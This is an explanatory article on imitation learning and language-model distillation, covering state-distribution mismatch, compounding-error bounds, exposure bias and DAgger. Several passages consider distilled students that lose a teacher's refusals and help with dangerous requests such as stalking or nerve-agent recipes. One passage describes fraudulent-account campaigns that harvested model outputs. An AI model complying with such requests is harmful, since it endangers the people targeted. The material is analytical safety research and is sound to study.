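# Imitating a teacher outside the states it has visited: state mismatch in distillation and the transfer of alignment

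## Teachers, students and the states on which training happens

In imitation learning, a system (the student) learns a task by copying a teacher that can already do it. The teacher may be a person, a planning program or a neural network. Robotics papers mostly call the pair "learner" and "expert". When both are neural networks, the process is usually called distillation, and developers train the student, typically the smaller of the two, to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

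A student can match its teacher in every situation covered by its training examples and still behave quite differently in others. If a developer only wants a cheaper translation model, these differences may make its translations less accurate. They become a safety concern when people have tested the teacher at length and trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but the public will use the student.

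### Policies, states and rollouts

At each moment, the driver of a car sees the road and turns the wheel by some amount. The view is the *state* and the turn of the wheel is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, and a *rollout* is one drive from start to finish. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied a nearly identical case, a kart-racing video game in which the state was a set of image features and a human player supplied the steering to copy.

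A policy's *state distribution*, written d_π for a policy π, is how often each state comes up when the policy drives many times for T steps each, averaged over the T steps. This distribution depends on the policy because steering determines what the driver sees next, so a careless driver sees the grass verge up close far more often than a careful one. The student's own actions therefore change which states it meets, which violates the assumption in ordinary supervised learning that the examples a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples.

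A language model fits the same description. It is a policy over next tokens (words or pieces of words), its state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and a rollout is one complete response. Each new token becomes part of the next state, so an algebra mistake in the third line of a solution remains in every later state of that response. The user supplies the prompt, but the model writes most of its own states. For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also includes the tools' outputs and any memory the model can read, so part of the state comes from the outside world.

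### The imitation loss

Nearly all the training methods in this field minimize some version of one quantity:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\Big[D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi_S^{\theta}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student with adjustable parameters θ, and D measures the distance between their action probabilities in state s, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The policy μ is whichever policy was driving or writing while the developers collected states. The loss is the average distance between student and teacher over the states that μ visits. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes this loss for language models. A chosen policy writes a response to a prompt drawn from a fixed collection, and the distance between student and teacher is measured at every token of that response and averaged.

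The main methods differ in their choice of μ. In *behavior cloning*, the oldest and simplest, μ is the teacher. Developers record the teacher at work and train the student to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. In *off-policy distillation* of a language model, μ is also the teacher, which writes responses that the student learns to continue as the teacher did. In *on-policy distillation*, μ is the student. The student writes the response, mistakes included, and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) defines a mixture in which a setting between 0 and 1 controls the share of training responses that the student writes, and the rest come from a fixed dataset.

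A developer wants to minimize the student's error in the states the student will actually meet. Ross and colleagues write down that objective first and behavior cloning second. The two formulas differ only in whether they average the error over the student's own distribution of states, d_π, or the teacher's. The first is harder to use in practice because nobody can calculate d_π in advance for a complicated environment. The developer has to run the student to sample from it, and each update to the student changes it.

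For D, most work on language models uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. *Forward KL* takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability over the student's and averages it over the teacher's choices:

$$\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)}$$

*Reverse KL* inverts the ratio and averages over the student's choices. Suppose only two tokens can follow a request, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.50. Forward KL is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.50), or about 0.64. Reverse KL is 0.50·ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.50·ln(0.50/0.01), or about 1.61.

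| Teacher (refuse, comply) | Student (refuse, comply) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL is large in the upper row because the student puts half its probability on a token that the teacher almost never picks. In the lower row, the student gives almost no probability to an option that the teacher uses half the time, which forward KL penalizes more heavily than reverse KL does. When a student is too small to match the teacher exactly, training with forward KL therefore tends to spread the student's probability over everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on a few of the teacher's likelier options.

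Behavior cloning on plain text belongs to this family even though the student receives only the tokens the teacher picked, not its probabilities. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the recorded token. Averaged over the teacher's choices, this loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how random those choices are. In the upper row of the table, the sum is 0.64 + 0.06. The student cannot change the entropy, so minimizing the average loss minimizes forward KL.

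Piskorz and colleagues distinguish two choices that are easily confused. The source of the text determines which states enter the average, and the direction of KL determines how to compare the two models at those states. People often pair forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text because, with a single sampled token per state, a token from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL and a token from the student gives one of reverse KL. With the teacher's full list of probabilities, any combination works, and the basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues uses forward KL on text that the student wrote.

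### Two students with the same training loss

A state with zero weight in the average contributes nothing to the loss, however a developer defines the distance. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give a three-state problem, adapted here to the car. The car starts in front of a bend, and the teacher steers it onto a straight road and stays there. In a drive of 100 steps, the teacher spends one step at the bend, 99 on the straight and none on the grass verge. Its state distribution is therefore 0.01 for the bend, 0.99 for the straight and 0 for the verge.

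Two students, A and B, learn from recordings of this teacher. Both turn at the bend and hold the wheel steady on the straight, exactly as the teacher does. On the verge, A steers back to the road, while B holds the wheel steady and keeps driving on the grass. The loss is the only measure that training uses, and for both students it is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0 × (the distance on the verge), which is zero. Another million recorded drives by the same teacher would not distinguish them, because those drives would contain only states in which A and B already agree.

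As long as nothing disturbs the car, A and B also drive identically, because a student that copies the teacher perfectly from the same starting point never leaves the road. Suppose that in one drive out of 100, a gust of wind pushes the car onto the grass verge at the end of the first step. A then spends one step on the grass and B spends the remaining 99 there, so the average over all drives is 0.01 steps per drive for A and 0.99 for B. A student that copies the teacher only nearly perfectly leaves the road through its own mistakes, even without wind, and further mistakes are more likely there (this is *compounding error*).

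The same thing can happen with text. Two students train on a teacher's answers to programming questions until both reproduce them perfectly, with zero training loss. When a user then asks for help stalking a former partner, one student refuses and the other helps. Unlike in the car example, no continuation of a prompt is strictly impossible for the teacher, because a language model gives every token some probability. An *unvisited state* here is therefore one so improbable that no realistic amount of training text would contain it.

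The student's behavior in unvisited states is still not random. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere, so training on the road will change what it does on the grass, often for the better. But the loss does not select between A and B, so this change comes from the network's starting point and the way it generalizes.

### Where the training signal reaches

We can sort states by who reaches them. The teacher reaches some in its ordinary work, such as being on the road or partway through a correct proof. All the methods above can train the student on these states, and they are the only states in the data for behavior cloning and off-policy distillation, apart from any that come from human-written reference texts.

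Other states come up only when the student acts, such as the verge after the student steers badly, or a half-finished proof with a false step in it. Song and Zheng point out that the teacher's original solution no longer describes how to continue from such a state. On-policy distillation is meant to provide training signal in these states by querying the teacher on the student's text. The states change during training because a better student makes different mistakes, so Song and Zheng count text by an earlier version of the student as off-policy for the current one.

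Once people use the student, it also reaches states that neither model reached in training. On-policy distillation does not remove these states, because it changes which model writes the responses but not where the prompts come from. In the loss as Piskorz and colleagues write it, the prompts come from the same fixed collection in both cases. If that collection consists of mathematics and code, it includes neither requests for a nerve agent recipe nor conversations with a user in despair. An agent that gets access to a company's email after training will also read tool outputs of a kind that no training rollout contained. These states may well matter most for safety, since harmful requests are a small part of what anyone would collect to teach a model to code.

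### Models derived from tested models

An *overseen model* here is one whose behavior people have tested and corrected. A *derived model* is one that developers trained on an overseen model's outputs or scores. An *alignment property* is a trait that people want the derived model to keep from the overseen model, such as refusing harmful requests, or avoiding harm even when that conflicts with a goal. Such a trait is a pattern of behavior across many states, some of them rare, and the derived model acquires it only as far as training on one set of states carries over to the rest.

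Frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI and others also offer distillation tools to their business customers, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Some developers distill from other companies' models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a developer of the open Olmo models describes them as distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled in large part from Chinese ones. Distillation appeals to developers because it lowers costs. A Swiss project produced its smaller models for less than 20% of what the teacher had cost to train (*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, 2026).

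The selection of states is especially lopsided when a model is distilled against its owner's wishes. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, targeted agentic coding and tool use. Such data would contain many examples of Claude writing software and few of it refusing requests. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that models distilled for coding keep strong coding abilities and learn little, if any, of the source's safety training. That is plausible given how the loss works, but the brief gives no measurements, and the companies behind such warnings have a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

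Authorized distillation does not guarantee an aligned student either. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's existing refusals. A developer could easily miss this because, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled students focus on whether they kept the teacher's task abilities.

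Whether alignment survives distillation can affect whether a model needs independent evaluation under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign the Code must have independent external evaluators assess their most capable general-purpose models. One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for instance one that has already been through the full assessment. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, and have no known differences, for example in its propensities or safety mitigations, that would foreseeably increase the risk materially. A small model distilled from an assessed one would usually meet the benchmark condition easily. The condition about known differences is harder to judge, because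 a refusal habit lost in distillation is a known difference only if somebody looked for it. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for uncertainty but does not specify how wide.

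## How a copying student's mistakes add up

An early system that learned to drive by imitation already ran into the problem of unvisited states. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small neural network that chose a steering direction from camera and laser range images. It drove a van along a 400-meter path through the woods at Carnegie Mellon University at half a meter per second. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, mainly because filming real roads in every kind of light would have taken too long. The pictures also showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training data included views from an off-center van. Pomerleau warns that a network learning from a human driver would need to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

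In a later version, the network learned in real time while a person drove. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded examples of getting back there. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this with software that turned each real image into 14 more, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had been elsewhere on the road. The software also changed the steering direction for each image so that the van would return to the point the driver had been aiming for. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

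The shifted images added states that the teacher had not visited to the training data. This worked because Pomerleau knew where the camera was relative to the ground, so he could use simple geometry to compute both the view from a wrong position and the right response to it, but few other tasks have a formula for doing this.

### The quadratic bound

Without this kind of help, a student can do far worse than you would expect from its error rate. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on how much worse the student does than the teacher, and this bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

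Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The student disagrees with the teacher with probability ε, averaged over the states the teacher visits. We can derive the bound by following the student up to its first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in a state that the teacher visits, where its measured error rate applies. If ε_t is this error rate at step t, the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After the mistake, the student may be in states that the training data did not cover. The derivation therefore assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 for the mistaken step and for every step that remains, which makes T − t + 1 in total. Writing J for a policy's expected total cost, we get

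$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

The second inequality replaces T − t + 1 with its largest value, T. The final equality holds because the T error rates average to ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the student disagrees with the teacher once in 1,000 decisions. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further consequences, the expected extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression gives a tighter limit of 5.05. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), gives 4.95 because it counts only the steps after the mistake.

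| Steps (T) | Extra cost if errors do not compound | Quadratic bound | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps the bound equals the largest possible cost and no longer rules anything out.

The three-state problem from *Interactive Imitation Learning*, with its bend, straight road and grass verge, shows that a student's loss can actually be quadratic. Suppose a student misses the bend in 10% of drives, lands on the verge, and holds the wheel steady there until the end. It makes no mistakes on the straight. The teacher spends 1% of its time at the bend, so the student's error rate on the teacher's states is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But each failed drive consists of 100 wrong actions, one at the bend and 99 on the grass. The average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong actions per drive, exactly T²ε. The calculation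 in the slides uses discounting, which makes later rewards count slightly less. With a discount of 1% per step, the teacher earns 99 and the student 89.1, so the loss is 9.9.

Something similar can happen when a model predicts a sequence of symbols. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a student with error rate ε makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

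mistakes over T outputs when it has to rely on its own previous output. This is the formula for a string of two symbols in which one error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error flips the string back. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it gives about 4.7 mistakes.

In both examples the student does badly because it cannot recover from its mistakes, or recovers only by accident. Bagnell and colleagues compare a person walking across a flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge, who may stumble no more often but risks falling off. Where mistakes are recoverable, algorithms such as DAgger, which trains the student on the teacher's choices in states the student reached, have an error bound that grows only linearly with T.

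### Why more steps need not mean more error

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the usual theoretical argument against behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that behavior cloning with log loss, the standard loss for language models, can avoid the dependence on T altogether. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem for a student that training selects from a finite collection Π of possible policies. After training on n complete rollouts by the teacher, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

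$$D_H^2\big(P_{\text{student}},P_{\text{teacher}}\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here P is the probability distribution over complete rollouts, and D_H is the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The number of steps does not appear on the right-hand side. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.0034, whether each rollout has 100 steps or 10,000.

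The proof uses the fact that the log losses over a rollout add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would take the teacher's action at every step. Minimizing the loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on complete rollouts, for which statisticians have long had guarantees in Hellinger distance. If a reward function scores each complete rollout between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most D_H (0.058 in this example) below the teacher's.

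The theorem is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which holds ε fixed as T grows. With a fixed number of rollouts, longer rollouts contain more examples, so ε can fall as T rises. When the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, the squared Hellinger distance is at least the probability that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a rollout. In the example, that probability is at most 0.0034. Spread over 100 steps, this is an error rate of at most about 0.00003 per step, and over 1,000 steps it is a tenth of that.

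The car example shows why log loss helps. Suppose one candidate student always turns at the bend and another turns only 90% of the time. If the teacher turned in all 100 recorded drives, the first student assigns probability 1 to those turns, while the second assigns 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 0.00003. Training with log loss would easily reject the second student, even though its error rate per step looked very low.

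The guarantee has several conditions, and real distillation may well violate them. Π must contain the teacher's policy, and training has to find the policy in Π that fits best. The total reward must stay between 0 and 1. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can reach T, and the limit on the lost reward grows in proportion to T. The student must also not become more complex as the task gets longer. A network that uses the same parameters at every step satisfies this, but ln|Π| grows with T if the student has separate parameters for each step.

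### Continuous actions

The theorem is also much less useful for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that it implicitly requires the student to reproduce the teacher's actions exactly, with high probability. That is feasible for words or chess moves but not for steering angles, where 3.001 degrees instead of 3 would count as a complete failure. From n noise-free examples of a smooth function on [0, 1], a student can learn to predict values to within about 1/n, but it will almost never predict one exactly. Rounding the angles makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can then compound.

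Simchowitz and colleagues' main result is that copying can fail badly even on tasks that look easy. They construct a family of tasks in which the teacher is deterministic and its steering changes smoothly with the state. The environment is *exponentially stable*, meaning the effects of any disturbance die out quickly, both with the teacher in control and with nobody in control. The student has only the teacher's recordings and doesn't know how the environment evolves. Every smooth, deterministic student does badly on at least one task in the family. Over T steps, its error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the teacher's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the student is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any training method that uses only recordings, including methods that know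 the reward.

The proof uses two possible worlds that the student can't tell apart because their recordings are identical. In the simplest version, the state has two coordinates. One varies in the recordings, and the other is always zero because the teacher never makes an error there. Copying the teacher along the visible coordinate removes the link between the coordinates that would otherwise have damped errors in the hidden one. Let *a* be the strength of the student's response to an error in the hidden coordinate. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the error by |1.5 + *a*| in the first world and by |*a* − 0.875| in the second. The right response is therefore −1.5 in the first world and 0.875 in the second. If the student picks −1.5 but is in the second world, its error more than doubles at every step. The best compromise is *a* = −0.3125, which multiplies the error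 by 1.1875 per step in either world, so a tiny error grows about 31-fold in 20 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested students on a simulated version of their hard system. Students trained by ordinary behavior cloning performed worse when run as training went on, even as their error on held-out teacher data fell. Random control signals eventually did better than every learned policy, because a stable environment damps random disturbances, while the learned policies amplified their own errors. This is strong evidence that validation loss can improve while performance declines, but only for a system designed to produce the effect.

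The result doesn't always hold for more complicated policies. Action chunking, a popular technique in robotics, commits the robot to several actions in advance, so that it doesn't react to its own errors during the chunk and the environment has time to damp them. In the experiments, students that used chunking avoided exponential error growth. Diffusion policies, which sample actions from a generative model and can vary their randomness with the state, also did better than ordinary cloning. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the environment is unstable without the teacher's control and the state has enough dimensions, errors grow exponentially for every method that learns from recordings alone, including these two.

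Better data can help too. If the teacher's states are spread out smoothly over a region, for instance because random noise disturbs its controls, simple behavior cloning is enough to get an error bound that grows only in proportion to T. Pomerleau's shifted images similarly widened the range of training states. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the exponential result does not apply directly to language models.

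### Students that cannot match their teacher

For language models, the more doubtful condition is that the student can represent the teacher's policy. A student smaller than its teacher may lack the capacity. The teacher may also have information that the student does not, such as readings from better sensors. Theorists call both situations *misspecification*.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the output length T matters again under misspecification. In their construction, at least one student in the collection is close to the teacher, with a squared Hellinger distance of at most, say, 0.001. Training with log loss nevertheless selects a student whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to T, until the distance reaches a constant. In worse cases, training with log loss fails to find a useful student, even though a good one exists and the optimization works perfectly.

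A student with a lower average error per token can still depart from the teacher in more of its responses. In a simplified case, one student matches the teacher perfectly on 99.9% of prompts and gets every token wrong on the rest, for an average error of 0.001 per token. A second student has a 0.0009 probability of getting any given token wrong, whatever the prompt. A loss that averages errors over tokens is lower for the second student. But in responses of 100 tokens, the second student departs from the teacher about 8.6% of the time, and the first only 0.1% of the time. A developer who wanted correct proofs would probably choose the first student. One who worried about dangerous requests would want to know which prompts the first student fails on.

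Changing the loss has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities at each step to modify log loss so that the squared distance is at most roughly T times the best achievable. They also prove that no method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each token can improve substantially on this factor of T, even if it queries the teacher during training. A procedure that compares candidate students on complete rollouts removes the dependence on T, but it requires too much computation to be practical. They show that, for a simple class of language models, no efficient algorithm can come close to removing this dependence, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography.

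These are worst cases, and some mismatches are harmless. Log loss still avoids the extra dependence on length if some available student is close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure than Hellinger distance. This divergence becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher sometimes does. A small student that is vaguer than its teacher may be less prone to compounding errors than one that rules out some of the teacher's responses.

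A limited student may also need to train on states its teacher does not visit. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of an expert who can walk a tightrope and a student who cannot. The paper proves that it helps to add training states that good policies within the student's abilities would reach. In the tightrope example, these might be the states along a nearby bridge, which extra footage of the expert on the rope would not contain.

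### Exposure bias in language models

A language model usually trains on text written by others, but when used it continues text it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the correct previous token during training with one the model generated. The model then trains partly on its own text, but its target is still the next token of the original text, which may no longer fit. If the original sentence is "She flew to Paris" and the model has replaced "flew" with "wrote", "to Paris" is a poor continuation to learn.

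Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. Rohatgi and colleagues cite several papers that observed quality worsening as models generate longer text, and note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this is a fundamental limitation of predicting one token at a time. The problem looks serious if each token has even a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer. Only 37% of 1,000-token answers would then avoid being ruined, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens.

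But the calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same and that mistakes are permanent. A model that writes a false line in a proof may correct it two lines later, in which case the mistake only makes the proof longer. Current models often write correct answers thousands of tokens long, so their rate of permanent mistakes must be tiny. The theorem of Foster, Block and Misra also shows that training on someone else's text is not enough to make errors grow with length.

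The evidence from degraded text is also hard to interpret because a long response gives a weak model more chances to go wrong, even if its earlier mistakes make no difference. Isolating exposure bias would require comparing how well the student matches the teacher after text the teacher wrote and after text of the same length that the student wrote. This is possible in distillation because the teacher can score both. A larger gap between student and teacher after the student's own text would be evidence of exposure bias, while equal gaps would suggest that the student is weaker everywhere.

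On balance, the theory suggests that exposure bias is most likely to cause errors when a small student copies a much larger teacher over long outputs. Much commercial distillation fits this description, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning or work as agents. Exposure bias is less likely to explain the errors of a student that could match its teacher closely and had plenty of data.

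### Good average reward and rare states

A student can satisfy every condition of the log-loss theorem and still behave terribly in rare states, because the theorem limits only an average. In the example with 10,000 rollouts, the student departs from the teacher in at most 0.34% of responses. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous and the teacher always refuses. The student could comply with all of these requests and stay within the limit. More rollouts would tighten the limit, but the student could still comply with dangerous requests that are rarer.

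The bounded reward must also fit both ordinary failures and disasters between 0 and 1. If a developer gives a good recipe a score of 1 and a bad one 0, instructions for making a nerve agent can't score lower than the bad recipe. The developer could instead give the instructions 0 and the bad recipe 0.999, so that the instructions lose a thousand times as much as the bad recipe. The theorem would still allow these instructions in up to 0.34% of responses, because that limit does not depend on the scores. Ordinary failures would also barely affect the score, since a student that got every recipe wrong would lose only 0.001.

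The guarantee also applies only to prompts from the training distribution, so a student trained only on programming questions could satisfy it and still help someone stalk a former partner.

Pomerleau encountered a harmless version of this on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network learned to follow the road in one direction, but when the van drove back the other way, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau found that the network's hidden units responded only weakly to the road and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which had worked just as well for steering on the way out.

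## DAgger: asking the teacher about the states the student reaches

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) gets training data for off-course states without a geometric formula like Pomerleau's. Ross and colleagues designed it to let the student go off course and then ask the teacher what to do in those states.

### The algorithm

1. Start with an empty dataset and any student.
2. In round *i*, combine teacher and student into one driver. At each step the teacher's action is carried out with probability β_i, and the student's otherwise.
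3. Let this mixture act for several rollouts of T steps, and record every state it reaches.
4. Ask the teacher for its action in each recorded state, including those where the student was in control.
5. Add these pairs of state and teacher action to the dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train a new student on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning, and go back to step 2.
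7. After N rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

Usually β is 1 in the first round, so the teacher chooses every action and the first student is trained by ordinary behavioral cloning. The simplest version then sets β to 0, so the students choose every action in later rounds. Other versions lower β gradually, for example by halving it every round.

The fourth step is the important one. The student's bad steering moves the car onto the grass verge, but the dataset pairs the view from the grass with what the teacher would do next.

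### What one mistake can cost

The guarantee for DAgger depends on a constant, u. It is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards and acts until the end. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher with probability ε, averaged this time over the states that the student itself visits. Then

$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\ \le\ u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

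To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine drives in which the student hands over to the teacher after t steps. Increasing t from 0 to T turns a drive entirely by the teacher into one entirely by the student. Each increase of one changes who acts at a single step, which makes the drive worse by at most u, and only if the two disagree there. Adding up the T changes gives the bound.

In the car example, suppose each step on the grass costs 1, and a student misses the bend in 10% of drives but has learned to steer straight back. It makes an average of 0.1 wrong decisions per 100-step drive, so ε is 0.001. The teacher would also need one step to get off the grass, so u is 1 and the expected cost is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with about 10 for the clone that stayed on the grass. If the verge were a cliff, every step after a missed bend would cost 1. Then u would be 99 and the expected cost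 9.9, even if the student agreed with the teacher everywhere except at the bend.

| Worst cost of one mistake (u) | Bound for T = 100 | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| T | 10 | 1,000 |

*Bounds on the extra cost for ε = 0.001.*

The last row repeats the quadratic bound. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with three small decision problems. If the teacher can recover in k steps, DAgger's cost grows as kTε, while behavior cloning's can reach T²ε even when recovery takes one step. If recovery is impossible, any algorithm's cost can reach T²ε. Later theorists call a small u *recoverability*, and *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that without it, DAgger's worst-case bound is no better than behavior cloning's. AI agents can't always meet this condition, because some of their actions, such as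 sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup, can't be undone.

### No-regret learning

The bound requires a student that makes few errors in the states it reaches, but those states change whenever the student is retrained. Ross and colleagues address this with ideas from *online learning*, in which a learner chooses a policy each round, observes its loss, and may then choose another. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that was best in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, even if the losses change unpredictably.

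In DAgger, a policy's loss in round *i* is its disagreement with the teacher in the states that round's student reached. Retraining on all the data chooses the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. This strategy, called follow-the-leader, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. It works because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. By round 50, the share is only 2%, so retraining changes the student little, and the next student reaches mostly the same states.

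Write ε_i for student *i*'s error rate in its own states, ε* for the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and γ_N for the regret after N rounds. If the students do all the driving, no regret means that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i\ \le\ \varepsilon^{*}+\gamma_N$$

At least one student is no worse than the average, so its error rate in its own states is at most ε* + γ_N. By the earlier bound, its extra cost is then at most uT(ε* + γ_N). The regret γ_N falls roughly as 1/N, so after about uT rounds it adds only a constant, and the remaining term, uTε*, grows linearly with T. When the teacher chooses some of the actions, the recorded states differ slightly from those the student would reach alone, so β must shrink toward zero.

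The proof doesn't ensure that ε* is small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that the bound relies on the student being able to achieve a low loss in the states it visits. A student trained with DAgger has to imitate the teacher on the road and on the grass with the same parameters, so a small student may make more mistakes on the road than a clone would. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the student's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks, so for modern systems it helps explain why DAgger works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

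DAgger also has little to fix in some cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that cloning alone removes the dependence on length if the student can represent the teacher's policy and has plenty of data. Spencer and colleagues cloned teachers on seven standard control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and in most cases the clone scored within the teacher's margin of error. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors.

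### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a harder problem, the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The student was a linear controller whose input was the screen image reduced to 25 × 19 pixels. Ross and colleagues collected one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, in each round.

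Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps by the human player, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With an earlier method called SMILe, which chooses at random among the students from different rounds, the student still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's student almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, which is far fewer rounds than the theory suggests for laps of 1,000 steps.

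In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each action. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from well before them, so its recordings never included Mario standing right up against one. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and DAgger's students travelled 2,980 units on average when they alone controlled Mario in every round after the first.

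When the teacher's share halved each round instead, the average rose slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that early students filled the dataset with thousands of nearly identical views of a stuck Mario, and that an occasional action by the teacher freed him to reach more useful states. But too much help slowed learning, and when the share fell by only 10% per round, the students were still improving after 20 rounds.

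The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A student that classified each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when the student was trained with the correct previous letter. DAgger, which used the student's own predictions of the previous letter during training, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because one misread letter changes only a small part of the student's next input.

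A recent robotics study tests more cleanly whether the choice of states matters, separately from the amount of data. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside and clear space around a target. They gave two students the same number of teacher labels, 26,373. The student trained on labels from only the teacher's states succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, while the one trained on labels from states a student had visited succeeded in 87.8%. The full DAgger procedure reached 90.7%, compared with 96.7% for the teacher, which could see every object even when the arm blocked the student's camera.

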